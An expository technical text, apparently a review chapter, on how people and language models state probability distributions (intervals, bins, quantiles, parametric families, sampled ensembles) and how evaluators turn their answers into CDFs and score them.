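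Winman and colleagues proposed an adaptive procedure that uses people's good probability judgments about given intervals to find a 90% interval. The person sees an interval and estimates the probability that it contains the true value. If the estimate is above 90%, the next interval is narrower, and if it is below 90%, the next one is wider. The procedure stops when the estimate reaches 90%. The final intervals were less overconfident than those people produced directly, but when the same people went back to producing intervals, their ranges were as narrow as before.

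Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) use a shorter, four-step version with experts. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the range contains the truth. The researcher then rescales the range to the required level. Suppose the analyst gives 88 to 112 thousand with a probability of 68%, and the researcher wants a 90% range. If the analyst's belief follows a bell curve, the correct range is 80 to 120 thousand. Widening the original range in proportion, by 90/68, gives 84 to 116 thousand, which has only an 81% chance of containing the outcome. The result therefore depends partly on the shape the researcher assumes.

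The small-sample model also suggests that experts using this method will overestimate the chance that a range contains the true value if they judge it using the same few examples that produced it. The students in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues judged other people's intervals, so they had to recall examples of their own.

### Spreading probability over the whole range

Haran and colleagues' method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), divides the full range of possible values into bins and asks for the probability of each, with a total of 100%. For the Pittsburgh temperature, the bins ran from "below 40°F" to "110°F or above" in steps of ten degrees. To obtain a 90% interval, a program starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins, or part of one, until their probabilities total 90%.

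In each of three experiments, intervals from bins had much better coverage than 90% intervals that participants stated directly.

| Quantity | Participants | Coverage, stated directly | Coverage, from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The two temperature experiments are weak evidence of how well calibrated people are in general, because everyone in an experiment was predicting almost the same weather, and one unusual week could have made most of them wrong together. The results for the presidents are better evidence because there were 16 presidents, spread over the twentieth century. They also show that bins don't remove overconfidence, since 77% is still well short of 90%.

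The intervals from bins were also wider, averaging 36 years for the presidents, compared with 18 for the stated intervals. At the 90% level, the interval score penalises a year of miss 20 times as heavily as a year of width, so an extra 18 years improves the score if it shortens the average miss by more than 0.9 years, counting hits as zero. Almost half of the stated intervals missed, and the bins moved each bound outwards by about nine years on average, so the average miss probably shrank by more than 0.9 years. The centres of the intervals were no more accurate, so the benefit came from the width.

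Haran and colleagues also reported that the benefit of using bins carried over to intervals stated without them. Participants who had used bins for eight presidents then gave intervals for the other eight that were 21 years wide on average, compared with 16 for participants who hadn't yet seen any bins. This would mean that the bins changed how people thought about the question as well as how they answered it.

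Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, could not reproduce the carry-over effect. They also doubted that bins make people less confident. People shown a row of bins may assign some probability to every bin, even those they think impossible, which would widen the interval without any change in belief. Comparing intervals from bins with stated intervals can't rule this out, because the two groups express their confidence in different ways.

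They therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered studies, participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences, and some also filled in bins. All participants then said how confident they were in their best guess. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their guesses were within five points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at 61%. Fans who filled in bins put it about four percentage points higher than fans who gave only a best guess. Across the ten studies, filling in bins usually raised confidence a little and never reduced it significantly.

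The likely reason is how people fill in the bins. Most participants put more than half of the probability in the three bins nearest their best guess, which seems to have persuaded them that the guess was right. When participants only marked which bins were possible, without giving probabilities, their confidence did not rise in the same way. In two studies, some participants marked the possible bins first and gave probabilities afterwards. As Hu and Simmons had suspected, more than 60% of them gave some probability to bins they had not marked as possible.

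In most of the studies where the comparison was possible, Hu and Simmons also found that bins implied wider 90% intervals than people stated directly. This is consistent with their other result because someone can put 75% in the three central bins and scatter the rest over distant ones, which gives the distribution both a tall centre and long tails.

Which result matters depends on the purpose. A psychologist who wants to cure overconfidence should care that bins made people more confident in their best guess. A firm that needs a distribution for booking lorries can score only what the forecaster reports, and a forecaster who puts 2% in a remote bin just because the bin is there may still score better. But if the tails come from the layout of the question, they depend partly on who designs the bins.

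The Washington experiment gives some evidence of this. Haran and colleagues varied the number of bins and the range they covered. Participants with 20 bins used about six of them, compared with about four for participants with 10. This difference was not enough to make up for the smaller bins, so coarser bins led to wider intervals. When bins were kept at ten degrees wide, doubling the total range made no difference to the width of the intervals.

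The range can still do harm if it excludes the true value. Haran and colleagues describe an online calculator from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac that accepted only annual house price changes between 0% and 100%. Users could not forecast a fall, while average US prices at one point were falling at 12% a year. An open-ended bin at each end avoids this error but leaves the shape of the tails unknown.

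Quantile questions fix the probabilities and ask for values, so the designer doesn't have to choose a range. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues used a series of surveys of 1,147 people to test whether quantile or bin questions better identify good forecasters. The quantile version asked for p5, p25, p50, p75 and p95, and the bin version asked for the probabilities of five bins. People's accuracy in the first forecasting survey had a correlation of 0.58 with their accuracy in the last one when they gave quantiles, and 0.26 when they filled in bins.

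Their simulations suggest that this is because nearly everyone who fills in bins gets a good score when the outcome falls where most people expect it, so the scores hardly separate strong forecasters from weak ones. If the outcome is a surprise, only a poor forecaster who made an extreme bet can get a perfect score. Quantile scores retain more information about skill because they depend on how far off each value was.

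This helps someone choosing forecasters, but it doesn't show that quantiles produce better calibrated ranges. Zhu and colleagues also found more errors and signs of misunderstanding with quantile questions. Some participants gave impossible answers, with quantiles that fell as the percentage rose.

### Other explanations for narrow ranges

The small-sample model explains the difference between producing and judging intervals well, but psychologists have also proposed other explanations, which lead to different expectations about how the question's format affects people's ranges.

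One possible reason is anchoring. People may start from a best guess and move outwards, but stop too soon. If so, asking for a best guess first should make ranges narrower, and asking about the whole range should make them wider. People give wider intervals when they fill in bins, which fits this account. However, Soll and Klayman's participants were less overconfident when they also had to give a median, which is a kind of best guess. In a study with 1,816 people, Hu and Simmons varied whether participants gave their best guess before or after filling in bins. Filling in bins raised confidence in both cases, so the order didn't matter much there. But the study measured confidence, not the width of ranges.

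Random error in the bounds can lower coverage even if the average width is right. Suppose the analyst's correct 90% range is 80 to 120 thousand, but each bound is equally likely to come out 10 thousand too high or too low. Deliveries have a 20% chance of exceeding an upper bound of 110 thousand and a less than 1% chance of exceeding one of 130 thousand. The average is about 10%, instead of the intended 5%. The same happens at the lower bound, so coverage falls from 90% to 79%.

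The random-error explanation predicts that formats combining several judgments will work better, because their errors partly cancel. It also predicts less overconfidence when people assign a probability to a given interval, since the errors in their probabilities can average out. But if random error were the only cause, a better format could raise coverage without widening the intervals, and bins made them much wider. Soll and Klayman concluded that random error explains some of the overconfidence and that the intervals are also too narrow on average.

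People may also prefer an informative range to a safe one. A guest who promises to arrive "between noon and midnight" will almost certainly be right, but the host would rather hear "between six and seven". This preference would explain why people give narrow intervals as "90%" and then assign a much lower probability to someone else's. If it is the reason, the requested level should also have little effect on the width, because the listener needs the same sort of answer at every level. Teigen and Jørgensen found that it did have little effect. But Hansson and colleagues found that both width and coverage clearly differed between the 50%, 75% and 100% intervals in their experiment, so people don't ignore the level altogether.

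If people gave narrow ranges mainly because they wanted to be informative, paying them under a proper scoring rule should help, because they would lose money by understating their uncertainty. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, paid their participants this way and still found overconfidence. They propose that people know they are uncertain but don't know how to include that uncertainty in a distribution.

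Suppose a firm's quarterly deliveries vary around a long-run average with a standard deviation of 12 thousand, and an analyst's uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 9 thousand. If the two errors are independent, a forecast for next quarter should have a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²), or 15 thousand. An analyst who reports 12 thousand accounts for the quarterly variation but leaves out the uncertainty about the average, so their 90% intervals will contain the outcome only about 81% of the time.

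In the first experiment, 594 people assigned probabilities to bins for quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a randomly chosen American city. Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated each answer was on a scale from 0 (equal probability in every bin) to 1 (everything in one bin). The average answer scored 0.44, close to the 0.40 of the real distributions. Because participants often favoured the wrong bins, their answers would have needed to score about 0.24 to be well calibrated. Participants seem to have had a fair idea of how much commuters differ, but to have made no allowance for being wrong about a particular city.

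Some participants also learned the true median for the city. Their answers were more accurate but no more concentrated than those of people who had to guess the median. In another experiment, some participants were told the most common bin for three questions but not for the next three. They did not spread their probabilities more widely on the later questions.

A third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a short maths test, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. One group estimated the share of people in the city's most common bin, whichever bin that was. The other group chose the bin they thought was most common and gave the probability that a random person would be in it. The second answer should be lower, because the chosen bin may be the wrong one, but the average answers were almost the same, 42% and 41%. The true figures were 41% for the most common bins and 28% for the bins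 participants chose.

Participants partly accounted for their doubts, as those who were less sure of having picked the right bin gave lower probabilities. But those who were very sure gave higher probabilities than equally confident people in the other group gave for the most common bin. That cannot be right on average, since no bin contains more people than the most common one. These high answers offset the low ones, so the overall average hardly changed.

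These results suggest asking people separately how much the quantity varies and how far off their estimate of its centre might be, and then combining the two answers as with the 12 and the 9 above. People's estimates of variation were close to the truth in these experiments, which don't show whether people could estimate the error in their centre as accurately.

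## How can a model state a distribution in its answer?

Researchers ask language models for distributions in much the same forms they use with people: quantiles, intervals, a centre with a spread, and probabilities of bins. The main practical difference is that a program usually reads the answer, so the prompt has to specify the answer's format exactly, and the program has to extract the numbers and build a full CDF from them. Each of these steps can change the distribution that gets scored.

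### Quantiles

Renda and colleagues ask for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles in their quantile prompt, and explain in words what the 5th and 95th mean. The model first writes out its reasoning, including known facts, possible data sources and edge cases, then puts each value between labelled tags so that a program can find it. Merrill and colleagues ask for five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, between fixed delimiters.

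The best quantile levels to ask for depend on the use. The firm that books lorries needs p90. If a model gives it only p75 and p95, at 108 and 120 thousand, a straight line between them puts p90 at 117 thousand instead of 115. Asking for p10 and p90 solves this but leaves 20% of the probability outside that range. Adding p1 and p99 would leave only 2% outside, but these are hard to check. Over 200 questions, outcomes should exceed a correct p99 about twice, but the count could easily be zero or four by chance.

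The simplest way to turn quantiles into a CDF is to join them with straight lines, as Merrill and colleagues do. Suppose a model gives the analyst's p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90 as 85, 92, 100, 108 and 115 thousand. Between 92 and 100 the line rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so *F*(96) is 0.375. This method treats all values between two neighbouring quantiles as equally likely, and the density jumps at each quantile. At 92, for example, it jumps from 0.021 to 0.031 per thousand units.

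A smooth curve avoids the jumps, but an ordinary cubic curve can overshoot, so that the CDF falls in places and some ranges get a negative probability. PCHIP (piecewise cubic Hermite interpolating polynomial) prevents this by setting the slope at each quantile to a weighted harmonic mean of the slopes on either side, which is closer to the smaller slope than an ordinary average would be. At 92, for example, slopes of 0.021 and 0.031 give 0.025. The documentation of a software library, *prediction commodity distribution*, lists a lower risk of overshooting on steep stretches as one reason to use PCHIP. The resulting curve has *F*(96) = 0.369, which matches the analyst's bell curve to three decimal places. But the straight line was off by only 0.006, so the choice of curve matters little when the quantiles are well spaced.

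Models, like some people, can also give quantiles in an impossible order. For example, no CDF has a p50 of 100 and a p75 of 98. A program can reject the answer, ask again or sort the values. Sorting always lowers the total pinball loss. The loss at level τ is τ(y − q), plus q − y if the quantile q is above the outcome y. Swapping two values between levels doesn't change the total of the second part, so only the τq terms affect the difference. In this example, sorting lowers the total by (0.75 − 0.5) × (100 − 98) = 0.5, whatever the outcome.

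But sorting also hides evidence of why the model's values were out of order. If it returns 115, 108, 100, 92 and 85, it has probably taken p10 to be the value with a 10% chance of being exceeded, and sorting fully corrects the mistake. A single value out of order in the middle is more worrying, because the model may not have been working from a distribution. Evaluators should therefore report how many answers they had to sort.

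Equal quantiles can be correct if the quantity is a whole number and the model is nearly certain of its value. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a question about how many countries had joined a treaty, where the answer was obviously 12. A test for its bot software now sets six percentiles, from p10 to p90, to 12. The software needs a CDF that keeps rising, so it moves repeated values slightly apart. An early version put most of the probability on 11 instead of 12. In another case, a run of repeated zeros stopped the program with an error.

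### The probability outside the outer quantiles

The five quantiles from 85 to 115 thousand leave 10% of the probability below 85 and 10% above 115. The model hasn't specified how this 20% is distributed, so the evaluator must decide. The table compares four ways to do this, all with straight lines between the quantiles. "Normal tails" extend each end with the bell curve that passes through the two outermost quantiles on that side. In the last row, the evaluator has set a range of 0 to 300 thousand and spreads each 10% evenly between the outermost quantile and the end of the range.

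| Rule for the outer 20% | p99 | CRPS, outcome 100 | CRPS, outcome 130 | CRPS, outcome 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put it exactly on 85 and 115 | 115 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 94.3 |
| Extend the last straight lines | 119 | 2.8 | 23.9 | 93.9 |
| Normal tails | 127 | 2.8 | 23.3 | 93.3 |
| Spread it evenly over 0 to 300 | 282 | 3.7 | 22.4 | 82.1 |

The first three rules give similar CRPS values. Spreading the tails evenly raises the CRPS by almost a point when the outcome is 100 but lowers it by more than 11 points when the outcome is 200. If the analyst's belief is correct, the exact distribution has an average CRPS of 6.8. Putting the tails on 85 and 115 raises that average by about 1%, and spreading them evenly raises it by about 11%. An evaluator who chose the range carelessly could therefore make a good forecaster look noticeably worse.

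The rule matters much more for other purposes. Either of the first two rules gives an outcome of 130 zero density, so the log score is infinite. A firm that wanted enough lorries for 99% of quarters would book for 115 thousand under one rule and 282 thousand under another, from the same model answer.

Software often makes this choice by default. *Package {distfromq}*, the manual for an R package that builds distributions from quantiles, lists a spline for the interior and normal tails as the defaults. Merrill and colleagues don't specify the tails beyond p10 and p90. Their main finding concerns the upper tail, but the tail rule is unlikely to explain it, because they saw the same pattern in a test that scored sampled numbers without using quantiles.

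### Intervals

Qin and Andriushchenko ask for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, each in its own tag and in the units used to resolve the question. Their prompt also states the interval's level, 90%. When they left the level out, coverage for GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 68%. A range without a level is also hard to score. When they asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montréal's 2027 population, its answer included an unrequested "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million, which could be a 50% interval or a 95% one.

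Other wording in the prompt can directly affect the width of the intervals. In their prompt for models with a search tool, Qin and Andriushchenko instruct the model to use wide intervals if it finds no relevant articles. The coverage they measure therefore depends partly on how well a model follows that instruction.

Two bounds don't determine the shape of a distribution. *How to determine distribution parameters from quantiles* considers a charitable programme whose cost-effectiveness has a p10 of 5 and a p90 of 15, and shows how to fit four families to such a pair. All four match both numbers exactly, but p99 is 16 for a uniform distribution, 19 for a normal one, 20 for a logistic one and 47 for a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail. Asking for the median as well would distinguish the Pareto distribution, whose median is 6.7, but not the other three, which all have a median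 of 10.

Leaving out the median does the most harm when the distribution is skewed. For the exponentially distributed case count in the earlier example, p5 is about 5, the median is about 69, and p95 is about 300. If a model correctly gives p5 and p95 but no median, an evaluator who assumes a normal distribution will put the median halfway between them, at about 152, and assign a 4% to 5% chance to a negative number of cases. An evaluator who assumes a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the count is normal, will put the median at about 39. Both would conclude that the model's central estimate was badly wrong, even though its interval was correct.

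### A centre and a spread

Turning a centre and a spread into a distribution requires choosing a family. Renda and colleagues let the model choose from three. The normal family suits quantities that are equally likely to fall above or below the centre, the lognormal suits positive quantities with a long upper tail, such as prices, and the beta suits proportions between 0 and 1. In one version of their prompt the model gives the family's own parameters, and in another it gives a mean and a standard deviation.

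The family's own parameters are easy to get wrong. A lognormal distribution's parameters, μ and σ, are the mean and standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm. If a model believes that the median price is $30, μ should be ln 30, or about 3.4. If it enters 30 instead, the median becomes e³⁰ dollars, or about 10 trillion. Renda and colleagues warn against this mistake in their prompt and tell the model to convert μ back into dollars as a check.

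A mistake in σ is harder to notice because it doesn't change the median. Suppose the model enters 3.4 for μ but 10 for σ, as if σ were measured in dollars. Its 90% interval then runs from about two millionths of a dollar to more than 400 million dollars. The prompt's second check, on the mean, would reveal this error.

Asking for a mean and a standard deviation in ordinary units avoids the logarithms, since a program can do the conversion. For a lognormal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*,

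σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2.

The wording still needs care. Renda and colleagues describe the mean in this prompt as an estimate of "the most likely value", but the two differ in a skewed distribution. One of the prompt's examples is a lognormal distribution for the average revenue of small businesses, with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150 (in thousands of dollars). Its most likely value is 158 and its median is 214, so a model that follows the description literally will give a mean that is too low.

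Some pairs of numbers fit no member of the family. A beta distribution needs *s*² to be smaller than *m*(1 − *m*), so it can't have a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A normal distribution can match any pair, but the result is sometimes absurd. For the revenue figures above, it would give a 5% chance that the average business has negative revenue.

Asking for a standard deviation also makes it easy to confuse uncertainty about an average with variation between individuals, because people commonly use the term for the latter. The prompt's example for men's height, a mean of 175 cm with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, clearly expresses uncertainty about the average. But the explanation beside the revenue example attributes the spread to "variation across industries and economic conditions", which could also describe differences between individual cases. Models tend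 to imitate examples, so this one could lead them to include individual variation despite the prompt's instruction to leave it out.

The choice of family also commits the model to tails that it may not have considered. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 12, the chance of exceeding 160 is about 1 in 3.5 million for a normal distribution and about 1 in 8,700 for a logistic distribution. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced a change from normal to logistic curves for people's forecasts and mentioned the "slightly less punishing tail behavior". A model that can choose only between normal, lognormal and beta distributions can't use a logistic curve.

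These families also can't describe two separate scenarios, although a beta distribution can peak at both ends of its range. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a strike. Deliveries will be near 50 thousand if it happens and near 100 thousand if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 6 thousand in each case. The overall mean is 90 thousand and the standard deviation is about 21 thousand. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation puts 15% of the probability between 70 and 80 thousand, where the forecaster expects practically nothing. Quantiles or bins could describe this belief much better.

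Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked models for parameters directly, such as "Beta(1, 1)", and some answers were strange. For typical correlations in psychology, several models gave U-shaped beta distributions, which concentrate probability near the two ends. This happens when both parameters are below 1. If both are 0.5, 41% of the probability lies within 0.1 of either end. Mistral 7B sometimes gave a first parameter of 1,000 or more. The sum of the two parameters acts roughly like a number of observations, and if both are 1,000, the 90% interval for a proportion runs only from 48.2% to 51.8%. These shapes may reflect the models' actual predictions, but the models may also have picked familiar-looking parameters without working out what they imply. Asking for the implied quantiles in the same answer would help distinguish these two cases.

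### Bins and thresholds

A model can state a distribution by assigning a probability to each of a set of bins. Selby and colleagues mention a version for human experts, the roulette method, in which the expert distributes chips over the bins. For the firm's deliveries, the bins might run in steps of ten from "below 70" to "130 or above". The analyst's probabilities would then be 1%, 4%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%.

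Adding the bin probabilities from the left gives the CDF at each boundary: 1% at 70, 5% at 80, 20% at 90, 50% at 100, and so on. Only 2% of the probability is in the two open-ended bins, so the tails matter less than with p10 and p90. But any quantile inside a bin has to be estimated. A straight line between 110 (80%) and 120 (95%) puts p90 at 116.7 thousand, compared with 115.4 thousand for the analyst's bell curve. If the probabilities total 97% or 104%, a program can rescale them to 100%.

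*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this format to predict how much faster a rewritten program would run on a graphics processor. The model saw the original and the new code and gave probabilities for eight ranges of speedup, from much slower to more than four times as fast. The ranges were logarithmic, meaning they were spaced by ratio rather than by fixed difference. Khan and colleagues chose coarse ranges because a twofold speedup is hard to tell from a threefold one without running the code.

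The choice of bins can reveal information about the answer. A model that knows nothing about the firm could put 12.5% in each of the eight delivery bins, and its median would be 100 thousand because the question's author centred the bins there. Part of the model's score would then reflect the author's knowledge. Using much wider bins, or the same bins for many questions, reduces this problem but gives less detail about each answer.

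Bins can also influence how a model reasons. Khan and colleagues print the reasoning behind one bad forecast, in which a model predicted that the new code might be ten times as fast. It then referred to the top bin, "extreme", meaning more than four times as fast, and chose it. The code ran at almost the same speed as the original. The model had already guessed too high for another reason, so the top bin did not cause the error. But the model did use the list of bins to settle on its final answer, and a different list might have led to a different one. Testing this would require asking the same questions with several sets of bins.

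A researcher can instead ask for the probability that the quantity falls at or below each of several thresholds. Each question is then an ordinary yes/no forecast, a format that is common in training data. If the researcher sends each question separately, the model can't infer the likely range from a list of thresholds, although a single threshold still gives a hint. But separate answers may conflict. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that deliveries are at most 110 thousand and a 65% chance that they are at most 120 thousand. A CDF with seven points also takes seven requests instead of one.

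### Unit errors, refusals and unreadable answers

Some answers look valid but use the wrong units. Renda and colleagues include a "Critical Unit Check" in their prompts, which tells the model to write 3.5, not 3500000, when the question is in millions of dollars. But the smallest model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, still misread units so badly that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models', and they excluded it from their main analysis. Excluding it makes sense in a study of what models know, but anyone using that model would still get the wrong numbers.

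A few such errors can dominate an average even on a logarithmic scale. On the log interval score of Qin and Andriushchenko, an interval that is a thousand times too high adds roughly 20 × ln 1,000, or 138 points. If this happened on 10 of their 1,000 questions, it would add about 1.4 to the average, which was only 7.3 for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who corrects answers that are wrong by a factor of exactly a thousand must not use the outcome to find them, since that would give the model help that no real user could provide. The evaluator can safely compare each answer with the last known value of the quantity instead.

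Other answers contain no distribution. Selby and colleagues had to guard against replies that offered code or advised the user to consult a real expert, so they gave the model an expert role and required a distribution in a fixed format. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, small models that failed usually wrote about how one might model the data instead of doing the task. Badly formed quantiles were less common.

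These failures are more common for some models and questions than for others. Merrill and colleagues excluded one older model after it gave no readable forecasts, and another after more than 30% of its answers failed. The small model Qwen2.5-7B gave readable answers for 97% of COVID-19 series but only 42% of housing series and 40% of measles series. On measles, it failed more often at longer horizons, which are harder to forecast.

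Dropping unreadable answers tends to make a model that fails on hard questions look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model has an average CRPS of 5 on the 80 questions it answers properly, and would have scored 20 on the other 20. Its reported average is 5, but its average over all 100 would be 8. Another model that averages 6 over all 100 would wrongly appear worse. Merrill and colleagues limit the problem by including a model in a test only if at least 80% of its forecasts there received a score. This rule still allows a gap as large as the one in the example, and it excludes the weakest models from any comparison between capability and accuracy.

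Comparing models only on questions that all of them answered makes the comparison fair, but those questions may be unusually easy. Replacing each failed answer with a fixed fallback forecast, such as the historical distribution, keeps every question in the test and resembles what a careful user would do. In training, it is simpler to penalize failures. Khan and colleagues gave unreadable forecasts a reward of zero, the same reward their Brier-based score gives a forecast that puts 100% on the wrong bin.

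### How tournament bots build a CDF

Bots in forecasting tournaments use these methods regularly because each bot must submit a complete distribution by a deadline. Metaculus requires 201 CDF values for a continuous question, which is one value per thousand units if the range is 0 to 200,000. Under Metaculus's instructions, the bot checks the question's range and scale, chooses percentiles such as p5, p25, p50, p75 and p95, joins them with straight lines, and adds a small uniform component so that the CDF rises everywhere.

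The uniform component also limits the penalty when a confident forecast is wrong. If the forecast is 1% uniform component and 99% the analyst's bell curve, the log score at an outcome of 160 thousand is 9.9, compared with 15.9 for the bell curve alone. The bot's tails therefore come partly from a technical rule rather than from the model's belief. The bot also has to set how much probability falls outside the range if its ends are open; if they are closed, it can't place any there.

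Metaculus reports that 173 bots took part in its spring 2026 tournament. According to its maker, the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, builds its CDFs from percentiles and "spikes", and checks them against the platform's rules before submitting. A spike is useful when one exact value is likely, such as when a central bank will probably leave its interest rate unchanged. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, came 11th and smooths its numeric forecasts with PCHIP. Another open-source project, *metaculus-bot*, lists PCHIP and "tail spreading" as enhancements for numeric questions. Metaculus doesn't claim that any part of the winner's design explains its result, and the bots also differed in their research methods and models, so we can't tell from the ranking which way of building a CDF is best.

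Many bots combine forecasts from several runs or models, and how they combine them affects the width of the final distribution. When Metaculus combines numeric forecasts for a team, it averages their CDFs. Suppose two forecasts are bell curves centred at 90 thousand and 110 thousand, each with a standard deviation of 12 thousand. Averaging their CDFs gives a standard deviation of 15.6 thousand, because the result includes the disagreement between the two forecasts. Averaging their quantiles instead gives a bell curve centred at 100 thousand with a standard deviation of 12 thousand.

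The table compares the written formats. Cost refers to what the model has to write and how many requests it takes.

| Format | What the answer determines | What the evaluator must add | Cost | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval with median | Three points on the CDF, if the bounds are named quantiles | Shape between the points, and tails | Three numbers | Missing or ambiguous level; wrong shape for lopsided quantities |
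| Five quantiles | Five points on the CDF | Curve between the points, and tails | Five numbers | Values out of order or repeated |
| Centre with a spread | The whole distribution, given a family | The family, unless the model chooses it | Two numbers and a family | Logarithm errors; population spread; thin tails; no separate scenarios |
| Bins | The CDF at every boundary | Shape inside bins, and open ends | One number per bin, plus the work of choosing bins | Hints about the answer; outcome in an open bin; totals other than 100% |
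| Separate thresholds | The CDF at every threshold | Curve between thresholds, and tails | One request per threshold | Conflicting probabilities |

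## What does asking the same question many times measure?

A program can also use a sampled distribution, built by asking the model for a single number in each of many separate requests. Sorting the *m* answers gives a CDF that rises by 1/*m* at each one. Weather forecasters call such a set an ensemble. The model never has to name a quantile or choose a distribution family, so it can't make most of the mistakes found in written distributions. However, the spread of the answers may not measure uncertainty at all.

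### Where the variation comes from

If a model answers immediately, its answers vary only because software draws each token at random. If it reasons in writing first, most of the variation may come from the reasoning, as in the earlier example of five runs. Suppose half the runs start from last quarter's deliveries and arrive at about 94 thousand, while the other half start from the same quarter last year and arrive at about 106 thousand. The spread of the ensemble then mostly reflects the choice of starting point. If neither line of reasoning includes the possibility of a strike, the ensemble omits that risk, however many runs it contains.

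A model that could state its uncertainty correctly might still give the same number every time it is asked. Suppose someone asks the analyst ten times for a best estimate. The analyst says 100 thousand each time, because nothing has changed between requests, but would still put the standard deviation at 12 thousand. Repeating the number is correct, since the median is the best single report under absolute error. The ensemble's lack of spread shows only that the analyst's best estimate is stable. A model that switches between several crude methods may instead give widely scattered answers to a question whose answer it could bound quite closely.

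It is more reasonable to treat samples as a forecast when a model simply continues a document. In pretraining, developers train a language model on existing text and use the log score to grade its prediction of each next token. The log score is proper, so the model does best by giving each digit its actual probability of coming next in such text. If the text is a column of past deliveries, random continuations should vary about as much as real columns do. This argument doesn't apply to a chat model answering a question, because its developers have since trained it for a different goal.

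### From digits to a density

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues introduced the first well-known method of this kind, LLMTime, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). They wrote a series as numbers separated by commas and had GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B continue it, without any question or instruction. For GPT-3 they put a space between digits, because its software otherwise split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. They drew about 20 continuations and used the median as the point forecast and the quantiles as the distribution. On eight real series, such as monthly airline passengers, LLMTime had a better overall CRPS and log score than ARIMA (a standard statistical method) and several neural networks trained on each series.

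Gruver and colleagues also showed how to turn digit probabilities into a density. Each new digit divides the current range into ten parts, so numbers with *n* decimal places correspond to bins of width 10⁻ⁿ. If *pₖ* is the probability that the model writes the number for bin *k*, spreading it evenly over the bin gives

f(x) = pₖ × 10ⁿ for every x in bin k.

If a model writes whole thousands and gives 97 a probability of 0.032, its density at 97 is 0.032 per thousand units. If it writes one decimal place and gives 97.3 a probability of 0.0032, multiplying by 10 gives the same density. A program that divides the series by 100 before showing it to the model must also divide the density by 100.

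Gruver and colleagues let the bin for 97 run from 97 to 98, which is right if the source drops any further digits. If the source rounds, the bin should run from 96.5 to 97.5. This half-unit shift is trivial for deliveries, but it matters for a count that is usually below five.

Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, extended the method to predictions that combine numbers with a description in words. They left the data in its original units, because the model may be able to infer something about the problem from the size of the numbers. They also ended every number with a marker, so that the text for 12 was no longer the start of the text for 120, and placed the examples closest to the target last in the prompt. With 50 samples per target, the open model Mixtral-8×7B had better log scores than a Gaussian process, a standard method for fitting curves with uncertainty,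 on 10 of 12 artificial functions. They also compared the density from digit probabilities with 1,000 samples at each target and found the two similar, judging only by eye.

Their best version samples several targets in sequence, adding each sampled value to the prompt before the model predicts the next. This captures how the targets depend on each other, which separate forecasts miss. Suppose the firm needs the distribution of a whole year's deliveries and each quarter has a standard deviation of 12 thousand. The year's standard deviation is 24 thousand if the quarterly errors are independent and 48 thousand if they are perfectly correlated, and the quarterly quantiles can't show which is closer. If each sample is a complete year, the program can add up its four quarters and estimate the year's distribution from the totals. However, the result depends somewhat on the order in which the model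 predicts the targets.

Later work has used digit distributions to train models and has looked for ways to avoid sampling. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, read the CDF directly from the digit probabilities. Every answer must have the same number of digits, so 97 becomes 097. Suppose a model's probabilities match the analyst's belief, rounded to whole thousands. To find the chance that deliveries exceed 115, a program follows the digits 1, 1, 5 and adds up the probability of turning off towards a larger number at each one. A first digit above 1 has almost no probability. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.517, and a second digit above 1 then has probability 0.101. A second digit of exactly 1 has probability 0.314, and a third digit above 5 then has probability 0.285. The total is

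0.517 × 0.101 + 0.517 × 0.314 × 0.285 ≈ 0.098,

which agrees with the analyst's p90 of about 115. One pass through the model supplies all these probabilities.

The program can also find a quantile one digit at a time. For p90, a first digit of 0 accounts for only 48% of the probability, so the first digit must be 1. Reaching 90% takes another 42 percentage points, which is 81% of the probability of values starting with 1. Repeating the step for the second and third digits gives 115. An equal-tailed interval takes two such searches.

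This saves a lot of work, but only in some settings. Yan and colleagues trained their models to write numbers in the fixed format, and a model without that training may give odd probabilities after a leading zero. The program also needs the probabilities of all ten digits, which commercial services may not provide. When Gruver and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step for GPT-3, and no usable probabilities for GPT-4. If a model reasons at length before answering, one pass gives only the probabilities of answers that follow one line of reasoning, so sampling is still necessary.

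### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the samples and the true value are independent draws from the same distribution. The earlier argument about recalled countries and Burma's population then works for any number of samples *m*. The true value is the smallest or the largest of the *m* + 1 numbers with probability 2/(*m* + 1), so the range of the samples contains it with probability

1 − 2/(m + 1) = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

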